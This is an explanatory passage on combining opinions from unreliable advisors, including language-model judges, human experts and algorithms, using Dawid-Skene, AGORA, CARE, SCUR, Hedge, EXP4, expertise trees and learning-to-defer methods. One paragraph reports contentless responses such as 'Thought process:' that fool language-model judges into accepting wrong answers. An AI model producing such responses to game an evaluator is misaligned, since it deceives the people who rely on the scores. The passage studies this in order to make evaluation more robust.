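For each decision, the model produces a posterior, the probability of each possible answer given everyone's opinions. The posterior can put nearly all the probability on one answer for one patient and split it almost evenly for another. An overall score for each anaesthetist would not show that difference.

The posterior also takes into account which answer each advisor gave. Suppose that half of a clinic's lesions are malignant and that three readers have these error rates:

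| | Answers "malignant" on malignant lesions | Answers "malignant" on benign lesions | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader A | 50% | 2% | 74% |
| Reader B | 80% | 20% | 80% |
| Reader C | 80% | 20% | 80% |

Reader A is the least reliable overall, so a rule that weights readers by overall accuracy will choose B and C's answer whenever they both disagree with A. But A almost never calls a benign lesion malignant. If A answers "malignant" and the others answer "benign", the odds of malignancy are 25 × ¼ × ¼, or about 1.6 to 1, so A is right with probability 61%. If A answers "benign" and the others answer "malignant", A is right with probability only 11%. A decider should therefore follow A in the first case but not the second, even though A is outvoted two to one in both.

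The posterior is a limited measure of decision-level reliability because it depends only on the advisors' answers. If each of the three advisors gives the same answer for two lesions, both lesions get the same posterior, even if one scan is sharp and the other blurred. *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty* (Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter, 2024) extends the model to let items differ in difficulty, among other things. But with a fixed panel and one categorical answer from each advisor, distinguishing two items with the same pattern of answers would still require further information, such as the advisors' confidence.

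### Language models as judges

Developers now use similar methods on language models that act as judges, rating the output of other AI systems. Human ratings are expensive, so a developer may have scores from several judges but little evidence of which judge is best.

Dawid-Skene can have too many error rates to estimate when there are few items. *AGORA* (Ahn, 2026) estimates fewer numbers by using the order of the rating scale. On a five-point scale, a Dawid-Skene confusion matrix has 20 free entries per judge, while AGORA needs five numbers. One measures how sharply the judge's ratings rise with quality, and the other four mark where the judge moves from one rating to the next, which captures leniency. Much like Dawid-Skene, AGORA alternates between estimating the quality of each item and estimating these numbers for each judge. It also learns how criteria such as coherence and relevance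 are related, so ratings on one can help estimate quality on the other.

A judge's weight in AGORA can vary from item to item. A judge that gives almost every good summary the top mark provides little information about which good summary is better, but its ratings may still separate the bad ones.

Ahn formed 100 random panels of five judges from ten language models and compared each panel's combined scores with human ratings of news summaries, dialogue responses and translations. The algorithm did not use the human ratings. The table gives the rank correlation between the combined and human scores, where 1 means an identical ranking and 0 means no relation. For each data set, Ahn tested random samples of 50 items as well as the full set.

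| | Summaries: 50 | All 1,600 | Dialogue: 50 | All 360 | Translations: 50 | All 19,725 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | .518 | .543 | .715 | .703 | .441 | .434 |
| Dawid-Skene | .514 | .561 | .702 | .717 | .420 | .438 |
| Average without the judge that agrees least | .538 | .562 | .719 | .710 | .452 | .437 |
| AGORA | .545 | .568 | .728 | .729 | .450 | .439 |

Dawid-Skene did worse than a plain average on every sample of 50 and better on every full set, perhaps because 50 items are too few to estimate its parameters reliably. AGORA beat the plain average in at least 95% of panels on every data set, but the improvement was never larger than 0.027. Dropping the judge that agreed least with the others achieved about three quarters of AGORA's gain on summaries and did slightly better than AGORA on 50 translations. This simpler rule may be good enough for many purposes.

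The gain depends on how much the judges differ in reliability. If all are equally reliable, a plain average already weights them correctly, and estimating their reliability only adds noise. Ahn proves, for a simplified version of the model and small variation in reliability, that the number of items AGORA needs to overtake the average falls with the square of that variation. In simulations with substantial variation, 25 items were usually enough.

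Ahn's method also assumes independent errors. For each data set, 39 to 46 of the panels contained two models from the same family, and AGORA still beat the plain average in 96% of those panels. This result is reassuring about accuracy, but it doesn't show that AGORA weighted the related judges correctly, because shared errors also harm the average. Ahn warns that the combined score inherits any bias that all the judges share.

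### Separating quality from other shared causes

In *CARE*, Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026) try to deal with shared errors directly by looking for hidden factors that make many judges' scores rise and fall together. One factor should be the quality of the answers, but others could be their length, style or formatting.

CARE first separates these widespread factors from direct links between particular judges. One version, CARE-SVD, then combines the scores based on how strongly each judge responds to the factor the method identifies as quality. Another version, CARE-Tensor, sorts the judges into three groups whose answers should be independent once the hidden factors are fixed. It then examines how the three groups vary together, using groups in place of single advisors in the three-advisor formula.

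The correlations don't show which factor is quality. By default, CARE treats the strongest factor as quality, which would be wrong if a shared preference for long answers affected the scores more than quality did. This is the textbook problem again. Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human-rated examples when the assumption seems doubtful.

They tested CARE on 12 public data sets, using between 11 and 20 fairly small language models as judges and comparing the combined scores with the labels supplied with each data set. CARE-SVD had the smallest average error on all six sets with numerical scores. The largest improvement they report is 26.8% over majority vote, on UltraFeedback. A plain average also did much better than majority vote on this set, and CARE's error was about 9% lower than the plain average's.

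On the other six sets, the judges chose between two answers or categories. These were the shares of items on which the combined verdict matched the label:

| | Majority vote | Dawid-Skene | CARE-SVD | CARE-Tensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 51.7% | 54.6% | 58.0% | 56.4% |
| CivilComments | 69.1% | 73.5% | 77.8% | 74.9% |
| PKU, better answer | 70.1% | 55.1% | 69.1% | 77.9% |
| PKU, safer answer | 69.8% | 54.8% | 69.0% | 73.1% |
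| SHP | 62.6% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 69.5% |
| Summarize | 60.0% | 70.5% | 69.5% | 81.4% |

Dawid-Skene did better than majority vote on three sets and worse on the other three. On the two PKU sets, it scored about 15 points below majority vote and only a little better than chance. Correlated errors are a plausible explanation, since they would have led the model to overestimate the skill of related judges, but the accuracy figures don't establish the cause. CARE-SVD also had mixed results, whereas CARE-Tensor beat majority vote on all six sets. The choice of CARE version therefore matters, but a team without labels couldn't check which one suited its data.

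Another test used responses that fool language-model judges without answering the question. When the response was only "Thought process:", a majority of judges accepted it as correct 67% of the time, while CARE-Tensor never did. When it was only "Solution", the majority accepted it 56% of the time and CARE-Tensor 37%. Every response in this test was wrong, so a method that rejected everything would have scored perfectly, and the test doesn't show whether CARE-Tensor also rejects more correct answers.

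CARE may need a large panel to work well. Ahn's comparison used five judges at a time, and CARE did no better than a plain average on samples of 50 items and only slightly better on the full sets. Five judges provide few correlations for separating several hidden factors.

### Whether to trust one verdict

A decider who knows that a panel is right 80% of the time still doesn't know which of its verdicts are wrong. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, address this with a risk score called SCUR, which estimates how likely a panel's majority verdict is to be wrong.

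The judges choose between two answers, A and B. SCUR uses the probability that each judge assigns to A, which contains more information than the vote alone. It estimates how strongly the panel as a whole prefers A, while allowing for each judge's general tendency to choose A and its sensitivity to the panel's preference. Three signs then raise the risk score:

- The panel's overall preference is close to even.
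- A judge's stated probability is itself uncertain, or differs from what the other judges' answers predict. The algorithm leaves out the judge in question when it makes this prediction, so that the judge can't confirm itself.
- The verdict shifts when the researchers swap the order of the two answers or change the instructions for judging them.

The algorithm converts each measure into a percentile by comparing it with the measure's values on unlabelled items, then combines the percentiles. One very high percentile is enough to make the total high. In one Chatbot Arena comparison, every judge chose A but the human label was B. SCUR gave this unanimous verdict a risk of 0.967 out of 1, mainly because the judges were unusually sensitive to the order of the answers.

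Ba and colleagues checked the scores in five data sets against the correct or human-preferred answers, which the algorithm had not used. Averaged over the five, the panels' majority verdicts were wrong on about 27% of items. Among the half that SCUR rated safest, 14.7% were wrong. When the safest half was chosen by a much simpler measure, how far the judges' average probability was from 50%, 17.4% were wrong, so most of the benefit came simply from using the judges' probabilities.

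SCUR's advantage was clearer when Ba and colleagues compared items with identical votes, meaning that the same judges had voted for A and the same judges for B. Dawid-Skene can't distinguish between such items. If one wrong and one right verdict with the same votes were picked at random, SCUR would rate the wrong one as riskier 69% of the time, compared with 61% for the simpler measure and 50% for guessing.

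The gains are useful but modest, and some of the evidence is thin. Two of the data sets lacked repeated judgments under changed conditions, so SCUR could use only the first two signs on them. Another data set left only 40 items for each test. More fundamentally, the method can reveal unstable agreement, but it can't detect a mistake that all the judges share and stick to. If they are confident, agree with each other, and keep the same answer when the conditions change, the risk score will be low even if they are all wrong.

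### Leave-one-out agreement

A simpler way to estimate reliability without labels is to measure how often each advisor agrees with the majority of the others. This leave-one-out agreement avoids rewarding advisors for agreeing with themselves, but it measures agreement with a majority that can be wrong.

Leave-one-out agreement scores each of the three advisors, who are right 90%, 80% and 60% of the time, only on questions where the other two agree, since otherwise there is no majority. If errors are independent, the three score 79%, 76% and 59%. The order is correct, but the gap between the best two shrinks from 10 points to 3 because the best advisor is compared with the least accurate reference. If advisors 2 and 3 share errors as before, the scores become 75%, 84% and 66%, and the best advisor again falls to second. Leave-one-out agreement is easier to calculate than the square-root formula,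 but it is also distorted by shared errors.

*CauTion* (Peng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach in causal discovery, the task of working out from data which variables cause which others. Its advisors are three statistical algorithms and a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. For every pair of variables, each algorithm reports a direct causal link in one direction or the other, a link of unknown direction, or no link. CauTion accepts the answer if all three algorithms agree and weighs the evidence if they don't.

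To set the weights, CauTion scores each algorithm by leave-one-out agreement, separately for whether a link exists and for which way it points. It scores the language model on 30 pairs on which the algorithms agreed, treating their answer as correct. The language model's share of the vote then depends on how far its score and the algorithms' score exceed 50%, with both margins cubed. If the language model scores 80% and the algorithms 90%, for example, its share is 0.3³ / (0.3³ + 0.4³), or about 30%. CauTion queries the language model only when the algorithms' vote is close enough for that share to change the result.

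Peng and colleagues defend the substitute labels with figures from their largest data set, which has 76 variables. The algorithms agreed on 96.6% of the pairs, and the answers they agreed on were 99.6% accurate when compared with the true causal graph. This accuracy is less impressive given that only 112 of the 2,850 pairs have a direct link, so answering "no link" every time would be right on 96% of all pairs.

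The final graphs were good, however. Peng and colleagues counted how many links they would have to add, remove or reverse to match the true graph for each of six data sets. CauTion needed the fewest corrections, or tied for the fewest, on all six. On the largest data set it needed 28, compared with 40 for the best single algorithm and 69 for the best rival method that used a language model. These results support the procedure as a whole, but they don't show that the reliability estimates were accurate.

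One of those estimates is open to doubt, because CauTion assumes that the language model is as reliable on disputed pairs as on agreed ones. In another test, Peng and colleagues used the language model alone to settle every disputed pair, and the results on two data sets, including the largest, were worse than those of a simple majority vote among the algorithms. They conclude that the model's reliability on disputed pairs is overestimated. This problem is likely to be common, since advisors tend to agree on easy questions, while a decider most needs to know whom to trust on questions where they disagree.

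## Learning whom to follow from outcomes

Outcome feedback shows which advisor was right when advisors disagreed, so it helps with disputed questions, where agreement is a poor guide. Computer scientists study how to use this feedback as "prediction with expert advice", where an "expert" is any advisor, even a poor one. In the basic setting, every advisor gives an opinion, and the algorithm commits to an answer and then sees the correct one, so it can score every advisor.

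The problem would be easy if one advisor never erred. The algorithm could follow the majority of the remaining advisors and drop every advisor who makes a mistake. Each time the majority was wrong, the algorithm would drop at least half of the remaining advisors. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) explains that this method makes at most log₂ *N* mistakes with *N* advisors, or three with eight. But once every advisor has erred, which usually happens soon, the algorithm has no one left to follow.

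### The weighted majority algorithm

The weighted majority algorithm, which the survey *Online Learning* (2018) credits to Littlestone and Warmuth, lowers an advisor's weight after a mistake instead of dropping the advisor. In the version below, each advisor starts with a weight of 1. The algorithm gives the answer with the most total weight, then halves the weight of each advisor who was wrong. The brackets show weights at the start of the round.

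| Round | Truth | Advisor A | Advisor B | Advisor C | Weight for yes | Weight for no | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes (1) | No (1) | No (1) | 1 | 2 | No, wrong |
| 2 | No | No (1) | Yes (0.5) | No (0.5) | 0.5 | 1.5 | No, right |
| 3 | Yes | Yes (1) | No (0.25) | No (0.5) | 1 | 0.75 | Yes, right |
| 4 | No | Yes (1) | No (0.125) | No (0.25) | 1 | 0.375 | Yes, wrong |
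| 5 | Yes | Yes (0.5) | Yes (0.125) | No (0.25) | 0.625 | 0.25 | Yes, right |
| 6 | No | No (0.5) | Yes (0.125) | Yes (0.125) | 0.25 | 0.5 | No, right |

The algorithm makes two mistakes, while a plain majority vote would make three. In rounds 3 and 6, A's good record lets A outvote the other two. A also outvotes them in round 4, but this time A is wrong and the others are right. The weights track overall reliability, so they can't be used to predict that A will fail in that round.

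If the best advisor makes *m* mistakes, the algorithm's own mistakes can't exceed:

2.41 × (*m* + log₂ *N*)

The proof tracks the total weight, which starts at *N*. When the algorithm errs, advisors holding at least half of the total weight gave the wrong answer. Their weights are halved, so the total falls to at most three quarters of its previous value. After *M* mistakes the total is at most *N* × (3/4)^*M*. It is also at least (1/2)^*m*, the weight of the best advisor after its *m* mistakes. Solving for *M* gives the bound, where 2.41 comes from log 2 / log(4/3). *A Theory of Optimistically Universal Online Learnability for General Concept Classes* (2025) uses the same argument for advisors who start with unequal weights.

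For the six rounds above, the bound is 6.2 mistakes, which is uninformative because the algorithm can't make more than six. The bound becomes useful in longer runs. If the best of eight advisors makes 100 mistakes in 1,000 decisions, the algorithm makes at most 248. This holds however the errors arise, even if the advisors copy each other or get worse over time, which is an advantage over methods that need independent errors. However, the algorithm in this example is only guaranteed to be right about 75% of the time, while the best advisor is right 90% of the time.

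A gentler penalty narrows the gap in long runs. If an advisor loses a fraction ε of its weight for each mistake, *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) bounds the number of mistakes by 2(1 + ε)*m* + (2 ln *N*)/ε. A small ε brings the multiplier on *m* close to 2 but slows learning. No deterministic algorithm can guarantee a multiplier below 2. Suppose one advisor always answers yes and another always answers no. For any deterministic algorithm, some sequence of correct answers makes it wrong every time, yet one advisor will be right at least half the time.

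### Hedge and its benchmark

Hedge avoids this problem by choosing at random. It follows each advisor with a probability proportional to e^(−η × mistakes), where η sets how strongly it reacts to a mistake. For a suitable η, its expected regret over *T* decisions, measured against the best single advisor, is at most:

√((*T*/2) ln *N*)

*Algorithms and Improved bounds for online learning under finite hypothesis class* (2019) proves a bound on Hedge's regret. The bound is the sum of two terms: (ln *N*)/η, which is large if the algorithm is slow to abandon bad advisors, and η*T*/8, which is large if it overreacts to single mistakes. With four advisors and 1,000 decisions, the best η is about 0.105, so each mistake reduces an advisor's weight by about 10%, and the regret is at most about 26. If the best advisor is right on 800 decisions, Hedge will be right on at least about 774 on average. Over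 100,000 decisions the bound rises to 263, which is about a quarter of a percent of the decisions.

Low regret here means doing nearly as well as the best fixed advisor, and that advisor may not be very good. In the earlier example of sharp and blurred scans, Hedge would learn to follow the AI almost always, even on blurred scans, where the clinician is right more often. Hedge would have very little regret and be right about 70% of the time, but following the better advisor for each kind of scan would raise that to 75%.

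One way to raise the benchmark is to treat rules as advisors. A rule such as "follow the AI on sharp scans and the clinician on blurred ones" gives an answer for every scan, so Hedge can weight it like any other advisor. With two advisors and ten kinds of scan, there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, such rules. Over 1,000 decisions, the bound rises from about 19 for the two advisors alone to about 59, a modest increase given that the benchmark is now the best rule. Computation is a bigger obstacle, since 64 kinds of scan would give more rules than any program could list.

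Low regret against a fixed benchmark is also less reassuring when the data shift. Wang (2026), in *When Individually Calibrated Models Become Collectively Miscalibrated*, combines several models' probability estimates and measures regret against the best fixed set of weights, but notes that even those weights are poor when the data shift. The algorithm raises a model's weight according to how much worse the combined prediction would have been without it, so a model that merely repeats what the others contribute gets little credit. In Wang's tests with shifting data, updating the weights reduced missed positive cases by 20 to 22%.

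### Bandit feedback

Weighted majority and Hedge need to know the correct answer, or at least a score for every advisor. A hospital that learns the correct diagnosis can check each advisor's opinion against it. But if the advisors recommend different drugs, the hospital learns only how the patient responded to the drug it gave. Computer scientists call this bandit feedback, after the "one-armed bandit" slot machine, because a gambler sees only what the chosen machine pays.

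With bandit feedback, a team that always does what has worked best so far can settle permanently on the worse option. Suppose a team follows one of two advisors at a time and sees only the results of the advice it takes. Advisor A gives good advice 80% of the time and advisor B 60%. The team tries each once and from then on follows whoever has the better success rate. There is a 12% chance that A's first piece of advice fails and B's succeeds. The team then follows B forever, because A's success rate stays at zero and B's can never fall that low. To avoid this, the team has to explore, which means sometimes taking an action that looks worse in order to learn about it.

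The best-known algorithm for this setting with several advisors is EXP4. It works as follows:

1. Each advisor recommends an action, or gives a probability for each action.
2. The algorithm adds up the weight behind each action and picks one at random, with probabilities based on those sums.
3. It sees the reward *r* of the chosen action. It estimates that action's reward as *r*/*p*, where *p* was the probability of choosing it, and sets the estimate for every other action to zero.
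4. It credits each advisor with the estimated reward of what that advisor recommended, and multiplies the advisor's weight by e^(η × credit).

Dividing by *p* makes up for the rounds in which the algorithm didn't try the action. Suppose advisors with 90% of the weight recommend drug X and one with 10% recommends drug Y. The algorithm gives Y one time in ten. If Y works, its estimated reward is 1/0.1, or 10. The other nine times the estimate is 0, so the average is 1, which is correct for a drug that always works. With η = 0.05, the estimate of 10 raises the lone advisor's weight by 65% before the algorithm rescales the weights. Estimates that jump between 0 and 10 are noisy, so a later version, EXP4-IX, adds a small constant to *p* to reduce the noise.

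One result can inform the weights of all the advisors. A simpler method treats each advisor as a slot machine and follows one at a time, but then each result updates only one advisor's record. According to the bounds collected in *Dealing with Expert Bias in Collective Decision-Making* (Abels, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021), the simpler method's regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of advisors. EXP4-IX's regret grows only with the square root of the logarithm of that number, though it also grows with the square root of the number of actions.

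### Combining biased advisors

Both of these methods are designed to match the best single advisor. Abels and colleagues argue that this is a poor goal if every advisor is biased, and that a learner should instead try to match the best weighted combination of opinions. Their method, Meta-CMAB, uses regression to predict an action's reward from the advisors' ratings of it. An advisor who is usually wrong can get a negative weight, so a low rating from that advisor counts in an action's favour. The most successful version explores when the advisors agree or disagree in unusual ways, since past results then provide little guidance.

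Abels and colleagues tested Meta-CMAB on simulated problems with 4 to 128 advisors, 4 to 128 actions and up to 10,000 decisions. Some simulated advisors were accurate, some gave random ratings, and some gave the reverse of the true ratings. Overall, Meta-CMAB earned the highest rewards. EXP4-IX and the one-advisor-at-a-time method earned rewards about halfway between those of Meta-CMAB and random choice. On average, Meta-CMAB overtook the best single advisor after about 100 decisions. A simple average of the advice did about as well as Meta-CMAB when all the advisors were better than chance, and no method could learn anything when all the advice was random.

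Combining opinions helped less when the advisors formed two groups that shared errors. Abels and colleagues explain this with a formula for the average of *N* equally good advisors. If each advisor has a squared error of *a* and the errors of any two have covariance *c*, the average has a squared error of (*a* − *c*)/*N* + *c*. Adding advisors shrinks the first term but does not change *c*.

They also used three sets of human judgments, with four people advising at a time. Meta-CMAB did best at telling real smiles from fake ones and at judging whether web pages were relevant to a topic, while a simple average did best at picking the strongest emotion in a picture. Meta-CMAB's two successes are less convincing because many items in those data sets had no known answer, so the researchers used a fifth person's answer as the truth. On those items, Meta-CMAB was learning to predict another person's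 opinion and would have been rewarded for repeating a mistake that people commonly make.

### Weights that depend on the context

Meta-CMAB gives an advisor the same weight on every decision. *Expertise Trees Resolve Knowledge Limitations in Collective Decision-Making* (Abels, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2023) lets the weights vary with the context. An expertise tree divides decisions into groups, for example by a patient's age, and learns separate weights for each group.

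The tree starts with one region and one learner. For each feature, the algorithm considers a few places to divide the region in two. At each one, it trains a separate learner on either side and estimates how much reward each would have received on the past decisions there. Past rewards are available only for actions that someone took, so, as in EXP4, the algorithm multiplies each reward by the new learner's probability of choosing that action and divides by the probability with which the algorithm chose it at the time. If any split would have produced more total reward than the single learner, the algorithm makes the one with the largest gain. It then looks for further splits within each part. For a new decision, it finds the matching region and uses that region's weights.

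Every split has a cost, because each learner sees fewer decisions. If a learner's regret over *T* decisions is *R*(*T*) and grows with the square root of *T*, a split that sends a share ρ of the decisions one way changes the expected total reward by:

Δ*T* − (√ρ + √(1 − ρ) − 1) × *R*(*T*)

Here Δ is the gain per decision from using the best weights on each side. In the scan example, three quarters of the scans are sharp and Δ is 0.05. If the regret over 1,000 scans equals Hedge's bound of 19, the split gains 50 correct answers and loses about 7 to added regret. Over only ten scans, it would lose slightly more than it gains. If the advisors are equally good everywhere, Δ is zero and the split only adds regret, by up to 41%.

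To test the trees, Abels and colleagues turned classification data sets into decisions with a reward of 1 for the right class and 0 otherwise. They divided the cases into 1, 4, 16 or 64 regions using two features. They simulated 4 or 32 advisors and randomly made each one either honest or adversarial (giving deliberately bad advice) in each region. The algorithms had 1,000 decisions to learn which features mattered, where the regions lay and which advisors to trust in each region.

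With more than one region, Meta-CMAB, which uses a single set of weights, failed to learn, while the expertise trees earned more than any other method that had to find the regions itself. With only one region, the trees did almost as well as Meta-CMAB, so searching for regional differences did little harm when there were none. As the number of regions grew, the trees fell further behind a learner that knew the true regions, which is unsurprising, since 64 regions leave about 16 decisions each. Irrelevant features also made the trees do worse, because some seemed to predict expertise by chance. This affected a faster version more, because it can't undo its splits. Another tree method, which followed only one advisor in each region, did worse than the expertise trees, partly because it learned about only one advisor at a time.

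This is good evidence that the method can find regional expertise, but it probably exaggerates the benefit in practice. An advisor who is honest in half of the regions and adversarial in the rest has almost no overall reliability to learn, so a single set of weights was bound to fail. A real clinician may be somewhat worse on blurred scans but will rarely be systematically wrong about them. *Wisdom from Diversity* (2025) applied expertise trees to less artificial advisors, in groups of people, language models or both. The trees consistently did better than simple averages, and they kept improving as more language models were added, whereas simple averages stopped improving beyond four. But the most common bias among the individual models also remained in the trees' combined answers, probably because the models were too alike for any weighting to cancel it.

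### Routing decisions to a model or a particular person

EXP4 and expertise trees collect every advisor's opinion before each decision, which is expensive when the advisors are people. In *Human-AI Collaboration with Bandit Feedback*, Gao, Saar-Tsechansky and colleagues (2021) instead send each case to either a model or one person. Their method learns from records of past human decisions, which show results only for the actions people took. It again divides each result by the probability of the action taken, which here is estimated from the records. The method can train the model together with the router that assigns cases, so that the model concentrates on cases people find hard.

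On a set of images labelled by 18 online workers, each correct label earned 1 and each human answer cost 0.3. The model alone earned 66.5, and randomly chosen workers earned 53.8 after costs. Routing each image to the model or a worker earned 77.1, or 79.2 when the model and the router trained together. That model was a neural network with only two hidden units. With eight, the model alone earned 77.7 and routing with joint training earned 86.4, so the gain over the model alone fell from 12.7 to 8.7.

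In a second data set, Focus, the same five workers answered every item, so Gao and colleagues could test whether choosing a particular person helps. The workers were right on 82%, 93%, 89%, 90% and 64% of items. The table shows total rewards after costs. The last column is calculated from the best worker's 93% accuracy and a test set of roughly 300 items, a size inferred from the other figures.

| Cost per human answer | Random worker | Model alone | Routing to the model or a random worker | Routing to the model or a chosen worker | Always the best worker |
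|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 250.3 | 231.2 | 250.3 | 270.4 | 279 |
| 0.05 | 235.3 | 231.2 | 237.5 | 257.3 | 264 |
| 0.1 | 220.3 | 231.2 | 239.7 | 245.2 | 249 |
| 0.3 | 160.3 | 231.2 | 230.3 | 229.8 | 189 |

Choosing a particular worker raised the reward substantially when human answers cost little. But always asking the best worker would probably have done at least as well, and Gao and colleagues did not test this. The router never used the worker who was right only 64% of the time. Picking at random among the other four would have earned about 266 when human answers cost nothing, close to the router's 270.4. Most of the benefit therefore seems to have come from avoiding one weak worker, which requires knowing only how reliable each worker is overall. The experiment doesn't show that the router learned who was best for each item.

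### Online deferral to several advisors

More recent methods learn during use instead of from a fixed set of records. They belong to a field called learning to defer, in which a model either answers a case itself or passes it to another advisor.

In *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts*, Dang, Montreuil and colleagues (2026) consider advisors who come and go and whose accuracy can change. Their algorithm uses the context to score each possible answer and each available advisor. It usually picks the option with the highest score and otherwise picks at random. In the version they analyse, the share of random choices falls from one half to a tenth by the thousandth decision and a hundredth by the millionth.

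The benchmark is the best fixed rule for scoring the options, which can send different cases to different advisors. This is closer to decision-level reliability than Hedge's benchmark, but the regret grows with *T*^(2/3) instead of the square root of *T*, except under a condition where the best action is rarely in much doubt. Ignoring constants, the regret over a million decisions is 10,000 instead of 1,000. The guarantee also requires, roughly, that a rule of this simple form can capture the best choices.

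Dang and colleagues tested the algorithm on 100,000 news articles in four categories. Each of three simulated advisors knew two categories and guessed on the others, and their specialities drifted during the test. The advisors were still highly accurate on the articles the algorithm sent them. In another test, using human labels for small photographs, the algorithm made better decisions than a rule based on the model's confidence. The news test shows that the algorithm can follow clear-cut specialities, but real advisors' strengths will often be harder to spot.

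An advisor who is often wrong can still be useful if the errors are predictable. In *A Query Is Not a Commitment*, Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026) give the example of a weather model that tracks daily changes well but always forecasts too high. Their algorithm learns how to correct each advisor's numerical answers while it learns whose answers are worth requesting. Early on, the corrections are poor, so a useful advisor looks bad, and if the algorithm stops asking that advisor, it never learns the right correction. The algorithm therefore gives extra credit to advisors whose corrected answers could still prove good.

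On four series of predictions, three of them based on real temperature or weather records, this method had a lower total loss than seven bandit algorithms that used the advisors' answers unchanged. It beat the best of them by 1.7% to 7.3%, depending on the series. Most of this advantage probably came from correcting the answers rather than from choosing advisors better. When Montreuil and colleagues gave two other routers the same correction method, one of them matched theirs on three of the four series. All the advisors were prediction models or simulated sensors, so the results don't show whether people's errors are regular enough to correct this way.

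Bandit methods may not suit every deferral problem. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) aims both to make good decisions and to limit how many advisors' answers a developer must pay for during training. It argues that a single reward can't easily express both aims, and that "the best policy in hindsight" is therefore an unclear benchmark.

### Late, selective and missing outcomes

Delay is often the least serious problem with learning from outcomes. A learner that receives each loan's outcome a year later uses old weights in the meantime, but it can eventually credit every advisor correctly. Wang notes that regret still grows only with the square root of *T* if the delay is short compared with the whole run. This result is of little use to a bank whose advisors change every year.

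Selective outcomes are more dangerous because they can mislead. A court learns whether a defendant reoffends only if it releases the defendant. Suppose an AI model is right on 90% of the 800 answers it is sure about and 50% of the 200 it is unsure about. If people check only the unsure answers, the measured accuracy will be 50%, while the true figure is 82%. Dividing each checked result by its probability of being checked can correct this, but only if every kind of answer has some chance of being checked. Gao and colleagues' method has a related weakness because it assumes that the records contain everything that influenced both the decision and the result. If doctors give a strong drug to patients who look especially ill, and nobody records how ill they look, the drug will seem worse than it is.

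Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, study a system that learns only some outcomes, and learns them late. A language model answers each question and reports one of several confidence levels. The system either accepts the answer and never learns whether it was right, or sends the question to a queue for human experts, who are always right in this setting. If the system overestimates the model's accuracy at some confidence level, it will accept all answers at that level and never discover the mistake.

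Their algorithm, KL-PBD, therefore assumes the worst that is still plausible. For each confidence level, it calculates a cautious lower estimate of the model's accuracy from the reviews so far. Over a run of 50,000 questions, a level with 18 right answers in 20 reviews gets an estimate of only 35%. With 180 right in 200, the estimate is 76%, and with 1,800 in 2,000 it is 86%. The algorithm sends a question to the experts if the estimate is below:

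1 − (cost of sending one more question) / (cost of a wrong answer)

The loss from sending a question includes the delay it causes for other questions in the queue. If a wrong answer has a loss of 10 and sending a question has a loss of 2, the threshold is 80%, so the system would still send questions at this confidence level after 200 reviews but not after 2,000. When the queue grows, the threshold falls and the system accepts more answers.

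Regret is measured against a policy that knows the model's true accuracy at each confidence level and faces the same queue. It grows with the logarithm of *T* if those accuracies are clearly above or below the relevant thresholds, and otherwise roughly with the square root of *T*. In tests on mathematical and medical questions with Qwen language models, accounting for the queue mattered a great deal when experts were slow and not at all when they could answer every question at once. The method assumes that experts are always right, which is a strong assumption. If experts made mistakes, the system would learn how often the model agrees with them rather than how often it is correct.

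If outcomes never arrive, an algorithm can only score advisors against its own estimate of the right answer. *MADDM* (Guo, Norman and Gerding, 2023) does this for yes-or-no decisions such as whether to grant a loan. It hires advisors one at a time until the next one's expected contribution is worth less than the fee, combines their opinions into an estimated answer, and then raises its trust in the advisors who match it. To explore, it draws each advisor's reliability at random from a range that narrows as evidence accumulates. In simulations it earned more than two alternatives in almost every setting. But the estimated answer can be wrong, so advisors who share a mistake can gain trust from it, as with the agreement methods. The method will then hire them more often and give their opinions more weight in the next estimate.

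## A trust indicator built on a contextual bandit

Like MADDM, Henrique and Santos's method compares each opinion with an algorithm's estimate of the right answer, but their algorithm learns from real outcomes. It is a contextual bandit, which chooses one option based on the features of a decision, then uses that option's outcome to improve later choices. Henrique and Santos use it in an indicator that shows a team which opinions to follow. They also propose a measure of how well a team has calibrated its trust in the past.

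### The trust calibration distance

For each decision, let *R* be the reward for the best possible answer and *r* the reward the team obtained. The trust calibration distance is the total shortfall over a sequence of decisions:

*T* = Σ (*R* − *r*)

If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, *T* is the number of mistakes. A team that is right on 70 decisions out of 100 has a *T* of 30. If a wrong answer earns −1 instead, as in one of the data sets that Henrique and Santos use, the same team has a *T* of 60. Comparing teams by *T* therefore makes sense only if they face the same decisions and rewards.

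Henrique and Santos interpret *T* as the reward lost through miscalibrated trust, and say that it is independent of the individual advisors' performance. This is true only in the sense that the advisors' accuracies do not appear in the formula. Suppose a team always follows an AI model that is right 70% of the time, then replaces it with one that is right 90% of the time. Over 100 decisions, *T* falls from 30 to 10, even though the team still follows its AI every time.

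*T* also counts mistakes that no choice between advisors could prevent. In the ten-case example, both advisors are wrong on two cases, so a team that picks the right advisor whenever there is one still has a *T* of 2. Even a well-calibrated team would have to know something about those two cases that neither advisor knew in order to distrust both. If the questions are yes-or-no, the team could then give the opposite answer, but with ten possible diagnoses, it would still have at least eight to choose from.

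If the team always ends up with an answer that one of its advisors gave, *T* is the sum of two losses:

- **Shared ignorance:** the best possible reward minus the reward for the best opinion on offer.
- **Poor choice:** the reward for the best opinion on offer minus the reward obtained.

When the team in the ten-case example always follows the AI, *T* is 3, of which 2 is shared ignorance and 1 is poor choice.

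Some of the loss from poor choice may be bad luck. Henrique and Santos equate *T* with cumulative regret, but contextual-bandit researchers usually define regret less strictly. For example, *A Practical Method for Solving Contextual Bandit Problems Using Decision Trees* (Elmachtoub, McNellis and colleagues, 2017) compares an algorithm with the option that has the highest expected reward in the given context. If 70% of lesions with certain features are malignant, and nothing else is known about them, answering "malignant" every time has no regret by this definition, but it still adds 30 to *T* for every 100 such lesions.

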